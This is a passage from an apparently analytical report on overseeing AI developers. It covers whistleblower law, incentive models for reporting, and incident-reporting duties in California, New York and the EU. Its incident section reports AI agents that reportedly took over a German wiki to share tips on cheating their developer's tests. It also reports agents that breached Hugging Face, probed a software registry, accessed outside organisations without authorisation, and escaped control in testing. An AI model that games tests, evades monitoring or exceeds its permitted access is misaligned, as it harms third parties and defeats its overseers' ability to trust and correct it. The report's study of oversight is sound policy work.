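Staff at an evaluator such as METR are in a different position because they work for the evaluator. California's general law stops METR from punishing them for reporting a violation, but they need protection from the developer, which can end METR's access. SB 53 does not forbid this, even if METR's staff have told the state about a danger or helped with a government investigation.

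The federal bill might not help METR's staff either. Its definition of an employer, in the text in the US Congress record, includes anyone who "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in return for work. METR refuses payment from developers, so its staff could fall outside the bill's protection. A lawyer might argue that free use of models counts as compensation, but a careful evaluator would not rely on that argument.

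The EU directive comes closest to covering evaluators. It protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation. It is less clear whether not inviting an evaluator back also counts. A law could forbid developers to withdraw access because of a protected report. But a court would then have to decide why a voluntary relationship ended, and a developer could avoid the risk by never inviting evaluators.

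### Should the law protect disclosures to private groups and the press?

Supporters of wider protection argue that under present laws, evidence goes to authorities that often lack the expertise, power or will to use it. Koch, who helps AI insiders speak out, and his two co-authors cite OpenAI, whose president signed a White House accord in late September 2026 in which developers promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later, the company dismissed three people, reportedly for sharing information with an outside safety group. Koch concludes that under voluntary self-policing, companies share what they want and hide the rest. He is an advocate, and OpenAI disputes that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns, but his point about the gap in the law doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals.

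The law also affects whether those who could sanction a developer can act together. A newspaper story informs customers, investors and insurers on the same day. They learn nothing from a report to the attorney general unless the attorney general acts publicly, which political pressure or a lack of legal authority may prevent.

Security officials and developers have serious reasons to object. An employee may not know which detail would help a foreign intelligence service, and nobody can take back a published secret. Details of an unrepaired software flaw or a method for making a pathogen could do more harm than the misconduct they reveal. A private group may have weak security, and almost anyone, including a rival company or a foreign government, can set up an organisation and call it a safety group. Employees can also be wrong, and a false alarm in a newspaper can damage an honest developer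 before anyone has checked it, whereas an official can investigate first.

American law has dealt with this conflict in two ways. In 2003, a federal agency warned its air marshals of a possible hijacking, then soon afterward planned to take them off overnight flights to save money. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, told a television reporter about the plan. The agency reversed it and later fired him. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that the whistleblower law for federal employees could protect him, because it covers disclosures to anyone unless a statute prohibits them or the information is classified. The agency's own secrecy regulations did not remove that protection.

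In 2011, a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The court held that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, protects reports to supervisors, federal authorities and Congress but not to the press. The federal AI bill follows the same model. Under it, an AI researcher who told a reporter about a danger to the public could have less protection than a government air marshal who did the same.

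AIWI proposes a compromise close to the European rule. The law would protect public disclosure if internal or official reporting had failed, would be futile, or could not deal with an imminent and serious danger in time. This gives companies and authorities a chance to act first and a reason not to ignore a report. The proposal's weakness is that a developer can train and release a model within the three to six months that a European authority may take. An employee would therefore often have to rely on the exception for imminent danger, without knowing whether a judge would later agree that it applied.

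A law could also treat private recipients differently from the press. It could protect employees who report in confidence to evaluators on an official list, and requiring those evaluators to meet security standards would address the worry about fake safety groups. The protection could exclude model weights, working attack methods and instructions for weapons, which an evaluator rarely needs to show that a company broke a promise. For example, an employee can tell METR that a required safeguard was switched off for three weeks without explaining how to bypass it. But the government would have to choose the groups on the list, and an administration that wanted to protect a developer could leave out the strictest ones.

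## When employees report, and when they are believed

Whistleblower laws limit what a company can do to someone who reports a danger. The employee still has to decide whether reporting is worthwhile, and the recipient has to decide whether to believe the report. An employee who expects not to be believed has little reason to report.

### What an employee weighs

An employee who knows of a breach has reason to report it if

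*hV* + *R* > *tC*,

where

- *h* is the chance that the report changes something,
- *V* is what that change is worth to the employee,
- *R* is the expected reward,
- *t* is the chance of retaliation, and
- *C* is what retaliation would cost.

Suppose an engineer would give up $500,000 to stop a breach, and a report has a 20% chance of stopping it. If she reports, she faces a 30% chance of retaliation, which would cost her $2 million in shares and future pay. The expected benefit of reporting is worth $100,000 to her and the expected loss is $600,000, so she stays silent. The table shows how various measures would change the comparison, again with invented figures.

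| Measure | Term it changes | Left side | Right side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| An anonymous channel halves the chance of retaliation | *t* falls to 15% | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| A protection law makes good half of her loss | *C* falls to $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Legal aid saves her $200,000 in fees | *C* falls to $1.8 million | $100,000 | $540,000 |
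| A programme offers an expected reward of $140,000 | *R* rises to $140,000 | $240,000 | $600,000 |
| The recipient has the power to stop the breach | *h* rises to 60% | $300,000 | $600,000 |

No single measure is enough here. Anonymity and legal protection together bring the right side down to $150,000, and adding the reward makes reporting worthwhile. Legal advice can also lower *t*, because an employee who reports to the wrong recipient may lose protection. AIWI recommends getting advice before raising a concern, even inside the company. It also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million, 85% of his family's net worth, when he left OpenAI.

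*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency poll of AI workers that points to the same fears. In the poll, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%). This is weak evidence about safety reporting, because the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, and "AI workers" may include few people at frontier developers. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for staff at six frontier developers, which should be more useful.

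One insider told AIWI, for its *Call on AI Companies*, that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and chose which insiders to quote, but the fear is plausible because an employee can sue over a dismissal much more easily than over a dull assignment or a missed promotion.

### How an investigation can expose the reporter

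Anonymity protects a reporter only if many people could have made the report. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) gives the example of two police officers on patrol. If one misbehaves, only the other sees it, so the officer who misbehaved would know who made an anonymous complaint. The paper also cites experiments in which anonymous channels did not make people more willing to report.

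Their model has an authority, a potential wrongdoer and one person who knows what the wrongdoer did. Here the wrongdoer can be a manager at an AI developer and the witness an engineer:

1. The authority commits to how often it will investigate after a report and how often it will investigate without one.
2. The manager keeps or breaks a safety promise, and threatens to harm the engineer if an investigation takes place.
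3. The engineer reports the breach or stays silent.
4. The authority investigates or does not. The manager sees any investigation but not the report, and carries out the threat if an investigation takes place.

In the paper's illustration, the manager gains 5 from a breach and loses 10 if the authority then investigates. He also loses 20 for each unit of harm he does to the engineer. The engineer gains 4 if she reports truthfully and the authority investigates, and 1 if it investigates even though she kept quiet.

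Suppose the authority investigates 55% of reports. If the engineer is free to report, the manager loses 5.5 on average from a breach, more than the 5 he gains, so he profits only if he silences her. If the authority investigates only after a report, he can do this by threatening harm of 4, which cancels everything she could gain by reporting. She stays silent, the authority doesn't investigate, and he keeps the full 5 without having to carry out the threat.

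Unprompted investigations make the threat expensive, because the manager has to carry it out even when the engineer has said nothing.

| Investigations without a report | Harm he must threaten to silence her | His average cost if he breaks the promise and silences her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 4.06 | 0.91 |
| 3% | 4.17 | 2.80 |
| 6% | 4.37 | 5.84 |

In the last row, for example, he faces an investigation 6% of the time. If investigated, he loses 10, plus 20 × 4.37 for punishing the engineer, for a total of 97.4. His expected loss is 6% of that, or 5.84, which is more than he gains from the breach, so he keeps his promise.

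The engineer's protection depends on the ratio between the rates of investigation with and without a report. If reports make an investigation 55 times as likely, an investigation almost proves that she reported. If they make it only nine times as likely, she can plausibly deny it. An authority may therefore get more truthful reports if it ignores some of them, because that lowers the ratio. With these payoffs, it can deter the manager at the lowest cost by investigating half of all reports and about 5% of the cases without one. If it investigated every report, it would also have to investigate over 10% of the cases without one to give her the same protection.

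A regulator could help hide the fact that an employee has reported by checking the logs of a few randomly chosen developers each year. Evaluators who work inside a company may help too. If METR's staff routinely ask Anthropic's teams for records, a manager cannot easily tell whether a particular request followed a tip.

Unprompted investigations help hide whether an employee has reported, but they take up honest companies' time, and if they are painful enough, a company may see less point in being honest. They also protect a malicious employee who makes a false report, a problem Chassang and Padró i Miquel call "empowering the scoundrels".

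In the model, silence can mean either good conduct or successful threats, so as long as the authority keeps to one policy, any number of complaints is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing. Changing the policy can help. The paper suggests first raising the rate of unprompted investigations until people start to complain, then raising the rates of investigation with and without a complaint in proportion. Because the ratio stays the same, witnesses have no new reason to keep quiet, so any change in complaints during this second step reflects a change in conduct.

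### Why several witnesses may all wait

When there are more witnesses, each is harder to identify, but each can also hope that somebody else will report. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose one report is enough to stop a breach, and reporting harms an engineer half as much as stopping the breach benefits her. If she is the only witness, she reports. If two witnesses reason alike, each reports with probability 50%, and there is a 25% chance that neither does. With five witnesses, the chance that nobody reports is 42%, and with ten it is 46%.

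Rewarding whoever reports first gives employees less reason to wait. If the reward halves what an employee loses on balance by reporting, the chance that all five stay silent falls from 42% to 18%. The US Justice Department pays only for reports of misconduct it does not already know about. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies that this gives employees a reason to go to the department before telling their employer. That is a drawback when the danger is urgent, because the company can usually switch a safeguard back on faster than a prosecutor can force it to.

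Many people try their employer first, even when a reward is available. AIWI cites data showing that three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first raised the matter internally. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* that the share was only half in lawsuits over fraud against the government, and that employees were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies.

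Witnesses have a different reason to wait when one report is not enough. The first to speak stands alone, perhaps for months, and may suffer retaliation before anyone backs them up. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, show that a careful offender can make this worse. If conviction brings a heavy punishment, someone who has wronged one person has good reason not to wrong another, because two accusers are more dangerous than one. Each victim can then expect to be the only one and to have no support. In the paper's model, reports become almost uninformative and offences become common. One remedy is a lighter punishment. An AI developer that feared joint complaints might similarly keep each breach within a single team.

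### Information escrows

In an information escrow, an intermediary holds each report until another matches it, so no witness has to be the first to come forward. Callisto runs one for reports of sexual assault. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) discusses how corporate whistleblowers might use one.

Suppose each witness decides independently, with a 10% chance of reporting openly but a 30% chance of depositing a report in escrow, because nobody sees an escrowed report unless another arrives.

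| People who know of the breach | Chance of at least one open report | Chance that the escrow forwards two reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 47% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |

The escrow works well when 20 people know about a breach, and two matching reports are easier to believe than one. When only two people know, it does worse than open reporting, and if it forwards their reports, the manager knows exactly who made them. Developers often restrict sensitive facts to very small groups, so an escrow may be weakest for the most serious evidence.

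Having an intermediary hold each report until another matches it has other difficulties. Two engineers may describe the same breach so differently that the intermediary doesn't match their reports. A manager could also deposit a fake complaint against himself to find out whether a real one was waiting. To prevent this, the intermediary would have to verify depositors' identities, which might frighten some of them away. A breach can also continue while a report waits for a match. The depositor could set a time limit, after which the intermediary either forwards the single report or asks whether the depositor still wants it held.

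Depositing a report in escrow might itself break an NDA, because the law rarely protects disclosures to private groups. An employee would face less legal risk if a regulator ran the escrow, or if a lawyer held the report for them.

### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

The best evidence on whether employees come forward is about fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed it.

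Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than the SEC (7%) or auditors (10%). The media and regulators from outside finance each exposed 13%. The media's share rises to 24% if the cases are weighted by the size of fines and settlements. The true share for employees may be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off journalists. On average, a company's shares lost 20% in the two days around the revelation, so investors react strongly once credible evidence of fraud is public.

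Rewards appear to make employees much more likely to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. Such claims are most common in healthcare, because the government pays for so much of it. In one study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for several other differences between industries, though they could not rule out every one. They found no sign that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers had any effect, but their data end only two years after it passed.

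Employees who exposed large scandals often said they suffered for it. In 45% of these cases, the whistleblower was not individually identified. Of those who were named, 82% alleged that the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their job.

In a later study with a bigger sample, Dey and colleagues used court records, a professional networking site and background checks to track as many as 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. Their 2019 paper concluded that the career damage was less severe than earlier research had suggested and that rewards seemed to make up for it. According to their summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a whistleblower under the act can expect about $140,000. Successful whistleblowers in the 2009 study collected $46.7 million on average, but most people who sue cannot expect nearly that much. For an AI researcher with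 $2 million in shares at stake, $140,000 would cover 7% of the possible loss.

Dey and colleagues (2021) found that when appeals-court decisions made whistleblowing more lucrative, lawsuits became more common without becoming worse. This is evidence against critics' worry that rewards attract weak claims. Although only 30% of the lawsuits they studied ended in a settlement, that share rose when whistleblowing became more lucrative. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases.

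Rewards may also prevent misconduct. Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work* reports an estimate by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee that the SEC's whistleblower award programme, introduced by the Dodd–Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, made corporate financial fraud 12% to 22% less likely. The article also mentions a Bloomberg investigation alleging that the programme's rules were often ignored and that it enriched law firms that had hired former officials.

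### What happens when NDAs become narrower

Rewards raise the benefit of speaking, whereas narrower NDAs lower the risk. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that, from 2019 and 2020, stopped companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. It used employer reviews on Glassdoor to compare industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rare, before and after the laws took effect, in these states and in others.

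According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), the average rating fell by about 6%, mostly at companies that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros". They also hid their identity less often, which makes a review more credible. An earlier version of the study also found more complaints to the federal agencies for workplace safety and discrimination.

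The researchers think employees were reporting experiences they would previously have kept to themselves, so workplaces had probably not become worse. Better employers benefited because job seekers could now tell them apart from the rest. A careful AI developer might gain in the same way if employees at every company could speak. News coverage of NDAs accounted for 20% to 30% of the effects on ratings and concealment, so a new law may do little if employees never hear of it.

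In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found that after states weakened NDAs that covered misconduct, the press published more about the affected companies, especially about legal problems and social responsibility. The articles became more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. Private information became public and reached people who could penalize the companies. The increase in coverage was concentrated among companies with large workforces and a lot of media attention. Frontier developers get plenty of attention, but some have few employees relative to their importance.

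### Which reports deserve belief

A sanctioner has to allow for reports that are dishonest or mistaken. An employee may lie because of a grudge or to get a reward, but honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem. For example, an engineer who sees that one safeguard is off may not know that another team has switched on a replacement.

Suppose a sanctioner expects a breach in 10% of periods. Employees report 30% of breaches, and also make a false or mistaken report in 3% of periods without a breach. After a report, the chance of a breach is about 53%. If a reward doubles both reporting rates, that chance stays the same, and the sanctioner learns of twice as many breaches. If the reward doubles true reports but triples false ones, the chance falls to 43%. The value of a reward therefore depends on whether it increases true or false reports by a larger factor.

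The legal scholars Casey and Niblett argue that making whistleblowers bear a cost if they lose can screen out weak claims. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf, and someone with poor evidence will hesitate to risk the expense. Their model implies that higher costs and lower rewards can sometimes improve enforcement. But the cost would also deter an AI employee who is right but cannot prove it, which may be common when the company holds all the records.

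At least four AI companies told the Future of Life Institute, for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they are not certain of a violation. This standard encourages early warnings but will also produce more mistaken ones.

Outsiders can check an insider's account much more easily when an agent has attacked another organisation, because the victim has its own records. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. Outsiders usually have no such records for claims about an unreleased model. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) describes a November 2026 Axios report that researchers at the two companies considered new internal models too powerful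 to use safely and accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. Customers could not test the models, so they had to decide how far to trust the researchers.

A document can prove an employee's claim, but copying one is often the clearest breach of an NDA. Copying can also identify the employee if the company's systems record who opened the file. An employee who reports to an official with the power to demand records can avoid some of this risk by telling the official the document's name, its date and the system that holds it. The official can then get the original from the company, and the original is better evidence than a copy that someone might have altered. Journalists and evaluators have no such power, so they depend much more on the employee's documents or on a second witness.

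### How far evidence about fraud applies to AI

The findings about fraud should carry over fairly well to factual claims about a developer's conduct. An investigator can establish whether a promised safeguard was running on a given date by comparing the record with a rule, much as they would to establish whether a hospital billed for treatment it never gave.

They apply poorly to judgements about risk. When an employee says that a model is too dangerous to release, the employee and the company may agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. METR and Anthropic, for example, read the same evidence and differed over an early warning threshold. A court cannot easily decide who is right before any harm occurs. If the company adds a safeguard and nothing goes wrong, it may still be unclear whether the employee prevented a disaster or was mistaken from the start.

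Rewards are also harder to design. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers from money that the government recovers, and the government recovers nothing from a danger that never materialises. Even for a proven breach, the reward may be small. If California paid 15% to 30% of a $1 million fine under SB 53, the whistleblower would receive $150,000 to $300,000. A larger reward would need another source of funds, and a fund that paid for alarming predictions would encourage employees to exaggerate.

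An employee can make a disputed judgement easier to assess by predicting something observable, such as a test the model will fail or a kind of incident that will happen within six months. Colleagues and officials could then check the prediction and, if it came true, give more weight to the employee's next warning. This helps much less with rare catastrophes, because the employee may have no earlier case in which to earn that trust.

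## What mandated reporting reveals, and to whom

Mandated reporting requires the company itself to report, so a legislature doesn't have to depend on employees brave enough to come forward. Developers must now report some incidents to authorities in California and the European Union, and New York's duty begins in 2027. The authorities keep most of the details confidential. These reports can still be enough to bring a sanction if the authority is willing to punish a breach alone, but customers and investors, who would need to act together to punish a developer, may learn almost nothing.

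### California publishes the promises but not the incidents

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would harm security if published, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

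Incidents are treated differently. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
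- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the deception category covers warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt.

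Californians cannot obtain these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The agency and the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, the agency must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. If a developer reported an incident in February 2027, the public might first read of it in January 2028, without the company's name. Suppose the annual report mentions one incident, and each of five developers is equally likely to have had it. A customer that stopped buying from one of them in response would have a four in five chance of punishing an innocent company.

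Large developers must also send the agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries cover a period outsiders rarely see, when a company is using a model it has not yet released. Only officials who need to know may read them, and the annual report does not have to cover them. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so an official who wants to check them needs technical staff and another source of evidence.

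According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the idea behind SB 53 is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims. The study concludes that California still has to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and its definitions largely follow California's. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will publish annual reports. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but none of these provisions applied to the incidents of 2026.

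Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

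The fixed deadlines come from the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they comply. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

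EU officials have to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports, and neither the act nor the code requires anyone to publish them. People can request documents from the Commission, but it can refuse if releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

| | California, incidents | California, internal-use summaries | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
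| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception by a model | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Similar to California's incidents | Serious harm of a listed kind |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of the most capable models |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
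| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt, and only for officials who need to know | Officials can withhold trade secrets and security details | Officials must protect confidential information |
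| What the public sees | Anonymised annual totals | Nothing | Annual reports | No regular publication |

### The German wiki incident

In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German website. They used it for roughly two months to share tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI was giving them, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) put the number of posts at about 18,000.

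OpenAI did not tell the public about the incident. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside researchers found the edits by searching the open web. Reuters broke the story on September 4. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. Nolan later wrote that the company had reportedly known for months.

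SB 53 was in force by then, but the incident probably did not meet its reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured. The agents were cheating on OpenAI's tests, which comes close to the law's category for deceptive models, but OpenAI could argue that this did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, even the attack on Hugging Face, a much graver case, fell below the threshold.

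The European duty is harder to apply. Filling someone else's website with posts could count as harm to property, but perhaps not as serious harm. Constantin found that the incident did not clearly fit the code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers agents that act on the open internet during a test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future.

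News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the EU about the wiki incident. On September 7, a Commission spokesman said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Nolan's article of the same day took this to be about the wiki, and added that the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report. Euractiv's account is later and more specific, so OpenAI had probably made no formal report about the wiki by then. Outsiders cannot check the reports because neither OpenAI nor the Commission has to publish them.

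A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of another OpenAI incident but had no formal report of it either. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious claim. Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

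After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. OpenAI was not required to answer, and it refused. In mid-September it announced its own reporting framework and disclosed further cases. Two weeks later it said it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. Each organisation then knew about its own case, but not necessarily about the others.

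Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends rules on which records developers must keep, and better ways to trace an agent to its developer. Tracing would matter in a case like the wiki, because a victim that cannot identify the agents' developer does not know whom to complain to.

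In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). A company that has just had to admit a breach has some reason to want its rivals to admit theirs. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

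### What officials can extract afterwards

Officials can use a subpoena to obtain facts that no reporting duty covers, but they must already suspect something to know what to ask for. The official inquiries of 2026 all followed incidents that were already public.

California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach and then served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

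The lawsuit nonetheless made an important private fact public. He writes that OpenAI had recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Customers, insurers and investors could all read that number on the same day. But the number does not measure severity, so a loss of control that engineers stop within a minute would count the same as an attack on another company. The court has not yet tested any of these allegations.

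Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53, the state's AI law, and have no threshold of deaths or injuries. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control when it knew its safeguards were inadequate, and that it broke its own internal policies. If he can prove this, OpenAI's public assurances will have made the company easier to punish, even though the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

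Less is known about the federal inquiry. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites press reports from the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers. The commission normally keeps its investigations confidential until it brings a case or reaches a settlement, so the public may never learn what it found if it drops this one.

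The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Here too, lawyers dispute how far the act applies, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

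On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers, a power that the members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI did not have.

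### Secrecy that lasts only if the problem is fixed

Authorities have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For example, they can keep a criticism confidential on condition that the company deals with it.

American audit regulation works this way. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. An inspection leads to publication, or not, as follows:

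1. The board writes a report. One part describes failures in particular audits, without naming the clients, and the board publishes it.
2. Another part criticises the firm's system of quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and checks its auditors. The board initially keeps this part confidential.
3. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to fix the problems and show the board what it has done.
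4. If the board is satisfied, the criticisms stay confidential. If not, it publishes them, though the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the decision.

In October 2011, the board carried out this threat against one of the four largest firms for the first time, publishing criticisms of Deloitte from a report it had issued in May 2008. In 2014, the accounting researcher Albert Nagy found that smaller audit firms lost market share after the board published such criticisms. The result suggests that clients respond to public criticism, though they may also have had other reasons to leave firms that were slow to improve.

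The earlier formula for deterrence applies here, with publication as the punishment. Suppose a repair costs the firm 10 and publication costs it 20, and the board publishes 90% of the time if the firm does not fix the problem and 5% of the time if it does. With δ at 0.9, the threat is worth 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.05) × 20 = 15.3, which is more than the cost of the repair, so the firm makes it. If inspectors accept half of all inadequate repairs, the chance of publication when the problem is not fixed falls from 90% to 45%. The threat is then worth only 7.2, and the firm is better off pretending to fix the problem.

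Silence is also easier to interpret under this rule than under an NDA. If the board has published no criticism after a year, either it found nothing to criticize or the firm satisfied the board, and a client that trusts the board does not need to know which.

Software researchers use a stricter version. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, privately reports a flaw to the product's maker and normally allows 90 days for a repair. It then publishes the technical details whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw, but if a repair arrives in time, it waits another 30 days so that users can install it. In 2025, the team also began to name the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw, so the public knows that the repair period has begun.

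### Adapting the rule to AI developers

An AI version would need an inspector with a legal right of entry. METR cannot be that inspector while developers decide whether to invite it back. The inspector would also need specific commitments to check against. An inspector can check whether a company has switched on a named safeguard, but two competent inspectors could disagree about whether it has "adequately" reduced a risk.

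Twelve months is much too long for AI, because a developer may release several models and rewrite its safety policy more than once in that time. A deadline of 60 days, or the date of the next major release if that comes first, would be closer to the pace of the industry. Publication should also be automatic unless the inspector certifies the repair. If officials have to decide again whether to publish, a company can lobby them to postpone publication.

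The published text could state which promise the company broke, for how long, and what it had failed to repair, without explaining how to exploit the weakness. If the inspector wrote this version at the start, when neither side knows whether anyone will read it, there would be less room to bargain over the wording later.

The rule could let companies commit a breach without penalty. Suppose that a safeguard costs 1 unit a month and a developer leaves it off. An inspector notices after six months and gives the developer 12 more months to fix the problem. If the developer switches the safeguard on just before the deadline, it has saved 18 units and the public never hears of the breach. With a two-month deadline, it would still save 8. Conditional secrecy therefore suits weaknesses that a company did not know about. For a deliberate breach, the authority also needs a penalty that still applies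 after the repair.

Inspectors may also be lenient because publication seems so drastic. A company may repair its paperwork instead of its safeguards, or try to find out what the inspectors will look at. In 2019, the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff had used leaked PCAOB lists of audits due for inspection. They reviewed and revised work on those audits before the inspectors arrived. An AI developer that knew which logs an inspector had chosen could do the same, perhaps much faster.

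### Does confidentiality make reports more candid?

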